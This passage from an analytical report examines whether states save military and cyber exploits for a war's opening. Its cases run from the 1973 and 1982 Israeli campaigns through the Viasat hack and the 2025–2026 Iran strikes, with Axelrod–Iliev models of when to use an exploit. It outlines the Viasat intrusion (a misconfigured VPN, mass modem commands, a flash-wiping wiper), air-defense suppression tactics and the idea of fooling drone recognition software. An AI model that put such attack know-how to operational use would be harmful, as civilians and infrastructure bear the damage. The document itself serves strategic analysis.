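Here too, Israel knew that the enemy had these weapons, but Bolia writes that it was shocked by how many there were. Egypt had also built earth mounds overlooking the Israeli side of the canal. Israeli observers took them for lookout posts, but when the attack began, tanks and Sagger crews appeared on top of them. Israel had prepared much more for war in the air than for infantry that could destroy tanks, which is close to Kim's description of a threat that planners noticed and then neglected.

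Early reports exaggerated the missiles' effect. Enemy tank guns hit at least three-quarters of the Israeli tanks lost in the war. Much of the early damage came from how Israel used its armor, which it quickly changed. Because a Sagger operator has to steer the missile until it hits, tank crews learned to fire at the launch point to spoil his aim. One tank in each group watched for launches so the others could take cover. Commanders also began sending infantry forward with their tanks, and they waited for Egyptian tanks to attack and shot at them from long range.

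The CIA thought these methods had reduced the threat to a manageable level within four or five days. Some units learned them later than others. On October 12, Israel sent 28 tanks against Tel Shams, a hill on the Golan front. Syrian infantry with Saggers beat them back, and only two tanks survived. Israeli paratroopers took the hill the next day with four wounded.

### Why the Israeli navy was ready

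The Israeli navy had been surprised six years earlier. A few months after the Six-Day War of June 1967, Egyptian boats fired four Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Elath*. Three hit, and the ship sank. The Styx steers itself toward a ship's radar echo, and Israel had nothing that could stop it. In the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971, Indian boats fired nine Styx missiles, and eight hit.

Israel replaced its large ships with small, fast missile boats and designed their equipment and tactics around the Styx. Israel's own missile had only about half the Styx's range, so the boats had to survive an attack before they were close enough to fire. A receiver alerted the crew when an enemy's search radar had found them. The crew tracked the incoming missile on their own radar, and when it was 10 to 15 kilometers away they fired rockets that spread chaff (strips like the wartime foil) across its path.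 Then they turned straight toward the missile at full speed, because a boat seen from the front returns a weaker echo. The builders had also coated the front of the superstructure with radar-absorbing material to weaken the echo. If the missile kept coming, the crew had a second chaff launcher and automatic guns.

In October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 50 Styx missiles, or 52 by Bolia's count, and none hit. Israel sank a dozen vessels, eight of them missile boats, and suffered slight damage to one of its own. Arab crews made Israel's task easier by leaving their radars on, firing from maximum range and heading for port. The CIA thought the naval battles made little difference to the war.

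Even so, they show what Egypt gave up by using the Styx in 1967. The missile sank one destroyer, and the Israeli navy then had six years to study it. Israel likewise developed jammers against the SA-2 after Egyptian crews had fired it in an earlier conflict. Israel could not jam the SA-6, which nobody had fired at an Israeli aircraft before the 1973 war. But early use did not always lead to a remedy. Egyptian soldiers had fired a few early SA-7s in 1970, and Israel still had no electronic defense against the missile in 1973, though it proved too slow and its warhead too small to bring down many jets.

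### Nine years of preparation for the Bekaa Valley

After the 1973 war, Israeli air commanders were determined to find a way to counter the missiles. A document dated January 30, 1974, set out what the air force had learned and called for a complete system for attacking missile batteries. Ivry, who later commanded the air force, describes the work in his chapter of the Italian Ministry of Defence volume. He writes that no single weapon would be enough without supporting intelligence, communications and training.

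In April 1981, after Israel had shot down two Syrian helicopters, Syria began moving missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. Israel considered attacking the batteries at once, but left them alone for more than a year because it was preparing to bomb a nuclear reactor in Iraq and was about to complete its withdrawal from the Sinai under a peace treaty with Egypt.

During that time Israeli drones flew near the batteries to identify their radar and radio frequencies. The journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that secret operations in May 1982 had produced much more information about the frequencies and the radars' coverage. Aircrews practiced for months against dummy missile sites in the Negev desert, training against the SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6, the three types Israel had faced in 1973.

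Israel invaded Lebanon on June 6, 1982, to drive out Palestinian forces. Two days later its drones spotted five more SA-6 batteries moving into the valley from the Golan, raising the total from 14 to 19. These batteries had been guarding the approach to Damascus, so Ivry took the move as a sign that Syria did not expect a wider war.

### The attack of June 9, 1982

The attack began at two in the afternoon. The order of events was roughly as follows.

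1. Israel kept at least two drones over the valley all day, sending back video, so that commanders knew where every battery was, including the mobile ones.
2. When Israeli aircraft took off, Syrian commanders ordered their own fighters to land. Ivry believed they wanted a clear sky in which the missile crews could shoot at anything that flew.
3. Drones flew toward the batteries first, and the crews switched on their radars to deal with them.
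4. Phantoms fired anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's own signal.
5. Once a battery was blind, other aircraft could come in close and bomb what remained of it.

A missile crew can defend itself against an anti-radiation missile by switching off its radar, but then it cannot guide its own missiles. The drones exploited this by drawing the crews' fire before the Phantoms came within reach. Israel had tried a simpler version of the tactic in 1973, when a single target drone drew 32 missiles and returned safely. *6 juin 1982 operation paix en galilee* (2025), from the French defense institute IRSEM, describes the Scout drone as Israel's answer to the missiles.

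Jamming Syrian radio helped only some of the time, because Israel also wanted to listen to it and could not do both on the same channel at once. Ivry said his staff had to work out "when to jam and when not to jam."

After about 20 minutes, Syria sent its fighters back up. Its pilots depended on controllers on the ground to direct them toward Israeli aircraft, and jamming cut many of them off. Radar aircraft that could see the whole battle helped the Israeli pilots. Ivry let only four of his fighters into the fighting area at a time, for a minute or two, so they wouldn't shoot at one another. He recalled that they shot down about 26 Syrian aircraft in the first half hour.

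Sources differ on the final score.

| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Missile batteries destroyed on June 9, out of 19 | 15 (The Jerusalem Post) | 19 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) |
| Syrian aircraft lost in air combat, over about three days | 82 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | about 90 (Italian Ministry of Defence) |

Another common account is that 17 batteries were destroyed on the first day and the rest on the second. The counts probably ended at different times, and Ivry received a report of 13 while the attack was under way. Ground fire brought down nine more Syrian aircraft. Israel lost no aircraft in the attack on the batteries or in the air battles, which Ivry attributed "mainly" to luck, given how many aircraft were crowded into the same airspace.

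The Syrians probably knew that Israel had drones, jammers and anti-radiation missiles, but they lacked details, including how well Israel understood their radars and how closely it was tracking their launchers. Syrian commanders grounded their fighters at the start, which suggests that they trusted the missile batteries completely.

### How Syria and the Soviet Union responded

Syria continued to rely on missiles. Within about two weeks it had moved new batteries into Lebanon, and a missile fired from Syrian territory shot down a Phantom that was circling nearby. Israeli drones followed the new batteries as they hid in villages, and aircraft destroyed three of the four, by Ivry's estimate. The Soviet Union then installed a missile with a much longer range, the SA-5, in Syria. The Heritage Foundation's *As Israel and the Arabs Battle, Moscow Collects the Dividends* called it a threat to Israeli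 air superiority. Syria also came to rely more on weapons that did not need control of the air. Ivry cited its defense minister as saying that the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and Syria began buying Scuds.

The Soviet air force's monthly magazine discussed the battle in 1983, and RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War* examined the article for clues to Soviet thinking. Years later, a Czech general who had been studying in Moscow in 1982 told Ivry that the defeat had shocked the Soviet military and helped bring about the political opening known as glasnost. Ivry said he could not judge the claim about glasnost, which comes from one guest at an official visit.

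### Spending the secret on a small war

Some Israelis thought the air force had used its methods too soon. In the Italian Ministry of Defence volume, Ivry recalls a briefing for former air force commanders where one of them objected that a limited operation in Lebanon had exposed weapons that Israel might need in a "real war". An enemy who had seen them would prepare countermeasures. Ivry wrote that he had thought about this a good deal before the war. He answered that the success deterred Israel's enemies, and that Israel had not had to fight a major war between 1982 and 2010. The deterrent effect is hard to test, because Egypt, the strongest of those enemies, had already made peace in 1979.

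The episode is mixed evidence for the claim that states save exploits for the opening of a war. Israel kept the method secret until it was at war, and used it on the fourth day. But diplomacy and the Iraqi reactor explain the delay better than any plan to wait for the most damaging moment. When the army needed air support in Lebanon, the air force used the method, although a bigger war might have come later. The years of preparation also show that such a method can remain useful for a long time if the enemy keeps the same equipment, though Israel was still collecting new signals shortly before the attack.

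### How long the surprises lasted

Israeli tank crews recovered within days in 1973 because their remedy needed no new equipment. A commander could explain over the radio that somebody should watch for missile launches. The air force could also change its targets and altitude in a few days, but this reduced its support for the army. It had to wait about ten days for ground troops to open a gap in the air defenses, and until nearly the end of the war for electronic measures against the SA-6. *On Flexibility* (Finkel, 2011) argues that armies rely too heavily on predicting an enemy's weapons, which generally doesn't work, and studies how they recover from surprise. The Israeli case fits this argument quite well, except that the navy predicted correctly and had by far the easiest war.

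Israel also had forces left to adapt with. After the worst four days it still had most of its aircraft, though the SA-6 had made the air force less useful, and it could bring tanks across the Sinai while its pilots worked out what to do. American weapons were on the way.

The Syrian batteries had about two hours to adapt, and anything their crews learned about the drones in the first twenty minutes was of little use once their radars were destroyed. Syria could recover over the following months because Israel did not want a general war and had ordered its pilots to stay out of Syrian airspace in the first days of the invasion. Syria might not have had that time against an enemy that intended to advance on Damascus.

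A drone force's ability to recover therefore depends heavily on what the exploit does. Panels that hide trucks from the drones would waste sorties and some of the drones, but those still in storage would be available once engineers had retrained the software. An exploit that made the drones reveal their own positions, or their operators', could leave very few drones to receive the retrained software.

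## Attacks on sensors, communications and air defenses at the start of recent wars

Israel used its method against the Syrian missile batteries on the fourth day of a war it had started for other reasons. Several wars since 2022 have opened with attacks on the enemy's communications and air defenses, so they are better cases to search for exploits that a state saved for the first hours.

A successful surprise on the first day of a war doesn't prove that the attacker held an exploit back. The attacker may have finished preparing the exploit the week before, the victim may have misjudged a weapon it knew about, or the attacker may have had more missiles. A case counts as a withheld exploit only if the victim was unaware of the weakness, the attacker could have exploited it earlier, and the attacker did exploit it when the war began.

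The second question matters most for AI, because if an attacker got a tool working only on the eve of war, we can't tell whether it would still have worked after two years in reserve. It is also the hardest to answer, since often only the attacker knows when the tool was ready. Several answers below are therefore "unknown", which does not mean "no".

| Attack | Victim unaware? | Usable earlier? | Spent at the opening? | Best description |
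|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat network, February 2022 | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Prepared access, possibly a withheld exploit |
| Russian missiles against Ukrainian air defenses, February 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Plain force |
| Pakistan's PL-15 missile, May 2025 | Yes, of its range | No known occasion | Yes | Misjudged equipment |
| Israel's smuggled drones in Iran, June 2025 | Partly | Probably not by much | Yes | Prepared access |
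| Israel's false summons to Iranian commanders, June 2025 | Probably | Probably | Yes | Possibly a withheld exploit |
| US cyberattack on Iranian air defenses, June 2025 | Probably | Possibly | No, on the tenth day | Prepared access |
| US cyber and space attacks on Iran, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unverified US claim |

### The attack on Viasat's modems

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to homes and businesses across Europe. In February 2022 the American company Viasat owned it, and a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran the ground network.

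According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. They then reached the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems, and sent commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands were of a legitimate kind and came from a trusted part of the network, so the modems carried them out. The attackers did not interfere with the satellite itself.

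The security company SentinelOne identified the malware that probably did the damage, a data-destroying program, or wiper, that it called AcidRain. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) explain that it overwrote the modem's flash memory, which holds data the modem needs to get online, and then restarted the device. AcidRain tried every possible device name and erased what it found, so it was not closely tailored to these modems. SentinelOne suggested that its makers may have wanted to reuse it elsewhere. If so, the part of the attack that could have stopped working before it was used was the way into Viasat's network, which a technician could have closed at any time by correcting one setting.

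The first signs of the attack appeared at 03:02 UTC on February 24, when modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic that pushed other modems offline. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe went offline over some 45 minutes. Accounts differ on whether the attack began just before or just after the first Russian missiles. Kerttunen and colleagues date the missiles to 02:00 UTC, while MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) puts the hack first.

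Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine, where most of the active modems failed, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running.

Ukrainian authorities restored satellite and internet connections within two days, and Viasat fully stabilized the network within several days. Individual customers waited longer. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reported that Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said the modems were "down and down hard" and had to go back to the factory. Viasat maintained that a factory reset would restore them, but it often found replacing them quicker and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March.

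Accounts still differ on how badly the attack hurt Ukraine's forces. Viasat said the government customers it managed directly kept their service, but contracts Reuters reviewed showed that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", and news organizations took him to mean military communications. Months later, in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he told the journalist Kim Zetter that they had misunderstood him. He said the army relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links only as a backup.

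Some of Zetter's readers objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, and that a backup matters most when the enemy is jamming the radios. Zhora also had a reason to play down a loss. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the attack to have a huge effect, and that mobile phone service never went down.

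Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for the Viasat attack. Whether it withheld the exploit depends on when its hackers first had working access, and Viasat's account gives no date for the break-in. The hackers must have found the management network and prepared the wiper before February 24, but they could have waited hours or months to use them. The political scientist Thomas Rid thought the attack had "required less preparation than assumed", according to CyberScoop, which would fit a short wait.

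### Cyberattacks and missiles in the wider invasion

The Viasat attack was the high point of the Russian cyber campaign. A few hours earlier, another wiper had struck Windows computers in the Ukrainian government, and CyberScoop counted roughly half a dozen wiper attacks in the first weeks of the war. Yet Ukraine's leaders and generals kept in touch by land line and radio throughout. In the database that Kerttunen and colleagues draw on, the Viasat attack has the highest intensity score, 4 out of 15.

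Ordinary jamming seems to have done more harm at the front than the attack on Viasat. The commander of Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade told *The Washington Post* that military communications there were "completely paralyzed", and officers had to drive to their troops to give orders. The Viasat attack may even have helped Ukraine in the end. Afterward, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, a rival satellite service that Ukraine later used to guide many of its drone strikes.

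Kerttunen and colleagues also raise the possibility that Russia wanted to push Ukraine's leaders onto land lines because missiles could cut them. If that was the plan, it failed because the missiles didn't cut the lines. Nobody outside Russia can rule out that possibility while Russia's plans remain secret.

Russia attacked Ukraine's air defenses by force, using missiles that Ukraine already knew could destroy a radar. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* reports that Russia struck more than 75 percent of Ukraine's air-defense sites in the first few days but did limited damage. Many missiles hit empty sites. Ukrainian crews had left some of them shortly before the attack, after American warnings, and others years earlier. By the ninth day, Ukraine had partly rebuilt its air-defense network and Russia had lost control of the skies.

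Anyone who stores an exploit risks the same problem Russia had with those outdated target lists. Russia had collected the locations for months and had agents in Ukraine to check them, but it did not know how many were useless until it fired. It may not have known even then, because CSIS found that Russian planners tended to assume every strike had worked.

### How India misjudged a Chinese missile

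On May 7, 2025, India bombed targets in Pakistan in response to an attack that killed 26 civilians in Indian Kashmir. Around 110 aircraft then fought in the dark for about an hour, each side staying over its own territory. Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10C fighters shot down at least one Rafale, a French fighter that no air force had lost in combat before.

Two Indian officials blamed the loss of the Rafale on a mistaken estimate of the range of the J-10's missile, the PL-15, according to the Reuters investigation *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025). They said the Rafale pilots thought they were out of range because they believed the missile could reach about 150 kilometers, a figure widely given for the export version. Pakistani officials said the missile that hit the Rafale had flown about 200 kilometers, and the Indian officials thought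 it had flown farther.

The J-10s also had the advantage of a data link, which gave them the radar picture from a surveillance aircraft farther back. They could therefore fly with their own radars off, so that a warning receiver would have no signal from the fighters to detect.

Many other details of the battle come from only one side. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, while Modern War Institute counted at least two independently confirmed losses. The head of the French air force said he had seen evidence of three. Pakistani officials also said they had disrupted Indian sensors and communications electronically. The Indian officials denied that this had blinded the Rafales, but they conceded that Pakistan seemed to have disrupted the Sukhoi, a Russian-made fighter whose systems India was now upgrading. This apparent disruption is the closest thing in the battle to the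 use of an exploit, but nobody has said publicly what the weakness was or how long Pakistan had known of it.

India did not know the PL-15's true range, much as Israel had lacked details of the SA-6 in 1973. But no public evidence shows that Pakistan had passed up an earlier chance to fire the missile, and India chose the date of the battle. If China deliberately published a low figure, the extra range would resemble a wartime reserve mode, but that too is speculation.

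India corrected the mistake without new equipment. General Anil Chauhan, its chief of defense staff, said his forces quickly "rectified tactics". By May 10 India was hitting Pakistani air bases and radar sites, at least nine by its own count. Officials on both sides acknowledged that India's BrahMos cruise missiles repeatedly got through Pakistan's air defenses.

### Israel's hidden drones and a false summons

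Israel attacked Iran at about three in the morning on June 13, 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that about 200 fighters used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets in the initial attacks. Israel announced on the fourth day that it had air superiority. It lost no crewed aircraft in the 12-day war, and one Israeli navigator claimed that Iran never fired a surface-to-air missile.

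Some of the first shots in Israel's 2025 attack on Iran came from inside Iran. In Defense One's *Mossad agents sabotaged Iranian defenses as airstrikes began, Israeli official says* (2025), an Israeli security official said agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had placed guided weapons near Iranian missile batteries. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials later told ProPublica that about 70 commandos, recruited in Iran and neighboring countries, had opened fire with drones and missiles. Truck drivers had brought in the weapon parts without knowing what they were carrying.

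These accounts are Israeli, and the Associated Press could not confirm everything its Israeli sources said. But its report, published by Arab News as *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI* (2025), also quotes Iran's police chief. He said on state television that the authorities had found several vehicles carrying small drones, and that "traitors" were flying some of the drones to distract the air defenses.

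The drones exploited a gap in Iran's air defenses. A long-range battery can hit a distant aircraft, but CSIS calls it helpless against a swarm launched from close by. Iran didn't know the weapons were in place, but it knew its air defenses were weak, because Israeli strikes in October 2024 had destroyed much of them. Ukraine had also shown what smuggled drones could do when it attacked Russian bombers earlier in June 2025.

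Israel had planned the operation for more than a year, and at least one team slipped into Iran only shortly before the attack. Israel seems to have built this access specifically for the attack and used it soon after it was ready. Much of the rest of the operation depended on force and practice. Israeli crews had been training against the S-300, Iran's best air-defense missile, since 2007.

ProPublica's sources also said that early in the air attack, Israeli hackers sent senior Iranian commanders a false message calling them to a meeting in an underground bunker, which Israeli jets then bombed, killing twenty people. The commanders probably would not have gone if they had known that Israel could send such a message. Israel could probably have sent one sooner, but could not expect it to work twice. This is perhaps the best candidate for a withheld exploit in these wars, but the details come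 only from the Israeli side.

In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Hezbollah said the blasts killed 42 people and injured more than 3,500. Its members were already carrying the pagers, so Israel could presumably have detonated them earlier. But the two sides had been exchanging fire for almost a year, so the surprise did not come at the start of the conflict.

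### An American cyberattack on the tenth day

On June 22, 2025, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. More than seven months later, several US officials revealed anonymously in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* that a cyberattack had helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft. Breaking into the systems at the fortified sites would have been difficult, so the operators attacked a device elsewhere on a connected military network. The officials would not say whether it was a router, a server or something else.

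If their account is right, the United States probably had this access ready while Israel was bombing Iran and saved it for its own raid. That wait would have been short, though the United States may have gained the access much earlier. The attack opened the American part of the war but came on the war's tenth day, so it fails the third question. Its effect is hard to judge because Israel had announced air superiority almost a week earlier.

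### The opening of the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time. Two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that US Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers" and had together left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". According to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, he also described months and in some cases years of planning, and said more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours.

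Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, called Caine's statement the most public acknowledgment yet of Cyber Command's part in recent operations. But Caine did not name any system that his forces had disabled or give evidence of the effect. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, published in the first days of the war, cautioned that early reporting was "at best speculative".

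Israel's part is better known because people involved described it to the *Financial Times*. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarizes their account. Israel was watching Tehran through nearly all of the city's traffic cameras. One showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked at the compound of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The cameras and hacked phone networks helped Israel confirm that Khamenei was about to meet senior officials there, and the allies timed the attack to the meeting. Israel also disrupted mobile phones near the compound so that nobody could warn his guards.

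Israel had been spying through the cameras and phones for years and had held back only the disruption. A state with access like this can gather intelligence while it waits, so it loses little by waiting. But someone who has found a way to hide trucks from a drone's classifier usually gains nothing from it until the trucks need hiding.

The digital advantage didn't last long. About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet nationwide. Uren doubts that this was only a response to hacking, since the government does the same during protests, but he thinks such measures may limit what cyberattacks can achieve once a war begins. The cameras also became less useful as the bombing changed people's routines. If the opening attack blinded Iran's air defenses, they recovered enough to be dangerous. Iran later brought down two crewed American jets, an A-10 and an F-15E, and 45 MQ-9 drones,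 according to Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*.

Iran had eight months to look for weaknesses in its networks between the cyberattacks that the United States claims to have carried out in June 2025 and February 2026. If both claims are true, either Iran failed to find the weakness used in the first attack or the United States had others. In January 2026, Cyber Command reportedly cut power in Caracas and disrupted Venezuelan radar and radios during the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. RUSI sees a pattern in Venezuela and Ukraine, in which cyberattacks matter most at the start of a campaign, when the attacker has the most control over conditions.

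These examples support part of the first premise, because they show that states concentrate prepared attacks on the opening of a campaign. There is much less evidence that states passed up earlier chances to use those attacks.

### Whether anyone deceived an AI system

There is no public evidence that anyone deceived or disabled an AI system in these opening attacks, although several of the armed forces had AI that an enemy could have tried to attack. India had fielded Akashteer, an AI-assisted air-defense network, in 2024 (Kreps, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). Israel used AI to sift intelligence on possible targets before its attack in June 2025. In 2026 the United States used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in Iran, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

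Klare also describes the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of that war. The bombing killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *The New York Times* reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. No public evidence suggests that Iran had misled the targeting software. A week into the war, a picture spread online that seemed to show American forces bombing an aircraft painted on an Iranian runway. Manojlović (2026) found in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* that the picture was made with AI.

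Before the first strikes, the United States and Israel set out inflatable aircraft and staged movements of armored vehicles to fool Iranian analysts who studied satellite images, according to Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets*. The striped trucks in Ukraine were meant to fool AI, but they appeared more than four years into the war.

A successful attack on AI could stay hidden for several reasons. The attacker would want to use the exploit again, or at least keep the enemy from repairing the flaw. The victim would not want to confirm that the attack had worked, and might need to reassure an export customer. The victim also might never find out, since a drone whose software mistakes a disguised truck for background may report an empty road. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that as military AI grows more complex, foreign interference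 will be difficult to tell from an ordinary malfunction.

The Viasat attack became public quickly partly because it hit civilians. Viasat had to explain the outage to tens of thousands of customers, and independent researchers could examine the malware. An attack on the recognition software in a military drone would leave little for outsiders to examine.

The lack of reported failures makes it unlikely that military AI suffered a major collapse at the start of these wars. A failure across a whole force would be hard to hide, and an American campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in a day shows no sign of one. Secrecy might not have concealed such a failure for long, since officials discussed the highly sensitive cyberattack of June 2025 with a reporter within eight months. A smaller failure, one that wasted a few dozen drones or sent some missiles at decoys, could easily have gone unreported.

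Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy specialist, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were close to ideal cases for supporting a conventional attack with cyber operations, and that she would not generalize from them to a conflict with China. Neither country was well placed to find and store exploits against American AI. China has more means to do so, and its forces have already practiced deceiving AI-assisted targeting.

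## When to use a secret weapon and when to wait

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that double agents, broken codes and new weapons all present much the same choice between using a secret now and saving it. The owner can usually surprise an enemy only by risking the secret. For example, a double agent who tells one important lie may never be believed again.

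Britain faced this problem in the Second World War, because acting too often on the German messages it was reading would have shown Germany that its codes were broken. The writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Britain left Coventry unprotected from a German air raid to keep that secret. Axelrod notes that Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed the story.

Axelrod warned that leaders may become overconfident in their ability to predict an opponent just when the stakes grow large. A leader learns how an opponent behaves mostly from minor events, when the opponent had little reason to risk its best secrets. Predictions based on those events can be right for years and then fail on the one occasion the opponent was waiting for. Axelrod also thought that better surveillance might increase the potential for surprise. A government that watches a rival closely sees a lot of routine behavior and may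 come to expect it to continue.

He illustrated the choice with a die. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and a player who stops collects $3 for every point showing. Accepting the first roll nets $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better nets $8.25, the highest average of any strategy. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, which cost $21, and a six pays only $18.

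### The value of an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), adapted this idea to software exploits. In their model, the owner of an exploit decides once a year whether to use it. The stakes, meaning how much the owner would gain by using it that year, change from year to year. The owner knows this year's stakes and how likely different stakes are in future, but not what they will be in any given year.

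Persistence (P) is the probability that an exploit will still work next year if its owner does not use it now, and stealth (S) is the same probability if the owner does use it now. Stealth is normally lower because the target may notice the attack. Both depend on the target as well as the exploit, since a careless target may take years to fix a flaw that a careful one would fix in a week.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. G(T) is the average gain on those occasions. The discount factor, w, reduces the value of future gains. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

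Let V be the total value of owning the exploit. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) and has a chance S of starting the next year with a working exploit, which is worth wSV today. In any other year the owner gains nothing but has the better chance P of keeping the exploit, worth wPV. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

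V appears on both sides because an owner whose exploit survives faces the same decision again a year later. Moving every term that contains V to the left, and dividing, gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

A low threshold T raises Pr(s ≥ T), so the owner uses the exploit more often, but the average gain is smaller and the risk of losing the exploit is higher. The best threshold maximizes V.

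Axelrod and Iliev also use a die, which sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6. In one of their examples, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. An owner who uses the exploit when the stakes are 3 or higher does so in two years out of three, for an average gain of 4.5. The numerator is then 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the exploit is worth 5.77.

| Use the exploit on | Chance each year | Average gain | Value of the exploit |
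|---|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 or more | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 or more | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 or more | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 or more | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 only | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

Small mistakes about the threshold cost little here, but an owner who insists on a six gives up almost half the exploit's value.

### Why persistence favors waiting and stealth favors use

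Using the exploit today cuts the chance of having a working exploit next year from P to S, so the owner gives up w(P − S)V. In the die example, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08. A roll of 3 is worth more than that and a roll of 2 is worth slightly less, so the best threshold is 3.

Higher persistence gives the owner more reason to wait, because an unused exploit is more likely to still work later. When Axelrod and Iliev set persistence at 0.1, with stealth at half of that, the owner did best to use the exploit on any roll. At a persistence of 1, the owner did best to wait for a roll of at least 4.

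Stealth, by contrast, lowers the threshold for using an exploit. A stealthier exploit is more valuable, which is a possible reason to save it, but using it also puts less of that value at risk, and the second effect is stronger. An eavesdropping tool that nobody notices is therefore worth using every day. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold fell from 3 to 1 as stealth rose from 0.1 to 0.8.

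The owner should also be more patient if rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. Suppose the six faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and nothing else changes. The owner should now wait for a 4, which pays 8. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics resembles this second die. But a criminal who uses an exploit to steal card numbers should start as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible, because the cards are worth about the same every week.

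### Waiting for a war

War is more extreme than either die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an exploit gains its owner 1 in a year of peace and 100 in a year of war, and that each year has a 5 percent chance of war. Let w and persistence both be 0.9, and let stealth be only 0.1, since an enemy whose drones suddenly stop finding trucks will probably investigate.

An exploit is worth 5 / (0.19 + 0.036), or 22.1, to an owner who waits for war. An owner who instead uses it every year, for as long as it works, gains an average of 5.95 per use, which makes the exploit worth 5.95 / 0.91, or 6.5. Most of that 6.5 comes from the chance that war breaks out in the first year. Waiting remains the better policy until persistence falls to about 0.27, when nearly three in four unused exploits stop working each year.

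The result depends on the other numbers too. Each row below changes one of them.

| Example | Value if saved for war | Value if used every year | Persistence at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 22.1 | 6.5 | 0.27 |
| Chance of war 1% a year | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| Gain in war 20 instead of 100 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| Stealth 0.7 instead of 0.1 | 25.1 | 16.1 | 0.77 |

With the original numbers, using the weapon means giving up about 16 in future value. The owner should therefore pass up an unexpected opportunity worth 10, such as a border clash, even though it is worth ten times as much as an ordinary year of peace.

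Waiting can be the right policy even if the exploit will probably be useless by the time war comes. With a persistence of 0.9, the chance that it still works when war breaks out is only about 34 percent, because the war may be decades away. With a persistence of 0.27, the chance is about 7 percent, mostly because war might come in the first year. The owner still waits, because even a 7 percent chance of gaining 100 is worth more than a certain gain of 1. States might therefore store many exploits against military AI and find, when war came, that most no longer worked. The first premise, that states hold exploits back, would then be true, but the second, that the exploits survive storage, would be largely false.

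These figures also depend on the kind of war. Axelrod points out that a secret about tanks has low stakes in a battle fought mainly in the air. Panels that hide trucks from drones would be worth little in a naval war, so their owner should count only the chance of a war in which trucks matter.

A long peace can be a reason to use a secret early. If the risk of losing the secret accumulates over the years, and important events are years apart, the secret may lose much of its value between them. William Harris suggested to Axelrod that the owner might then gain more by using it in peacetime to influence what the other side buys. A government that showed that its rival's drones could be fooled might persuade the rival to cancel them, which could be worth far more than the value of 1 assumed here.

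The formula gives a reason to save an exploit for war, but little reason to use it as soon as war begins. That requires a further assumption. The owner might expect persistence to drop once fighting starts, because the enemy's engineers will be updating software every week, or might expect the greatest gain before the enemy has had time to adapt.

### Stuxnet, Aramco and China's rare earths

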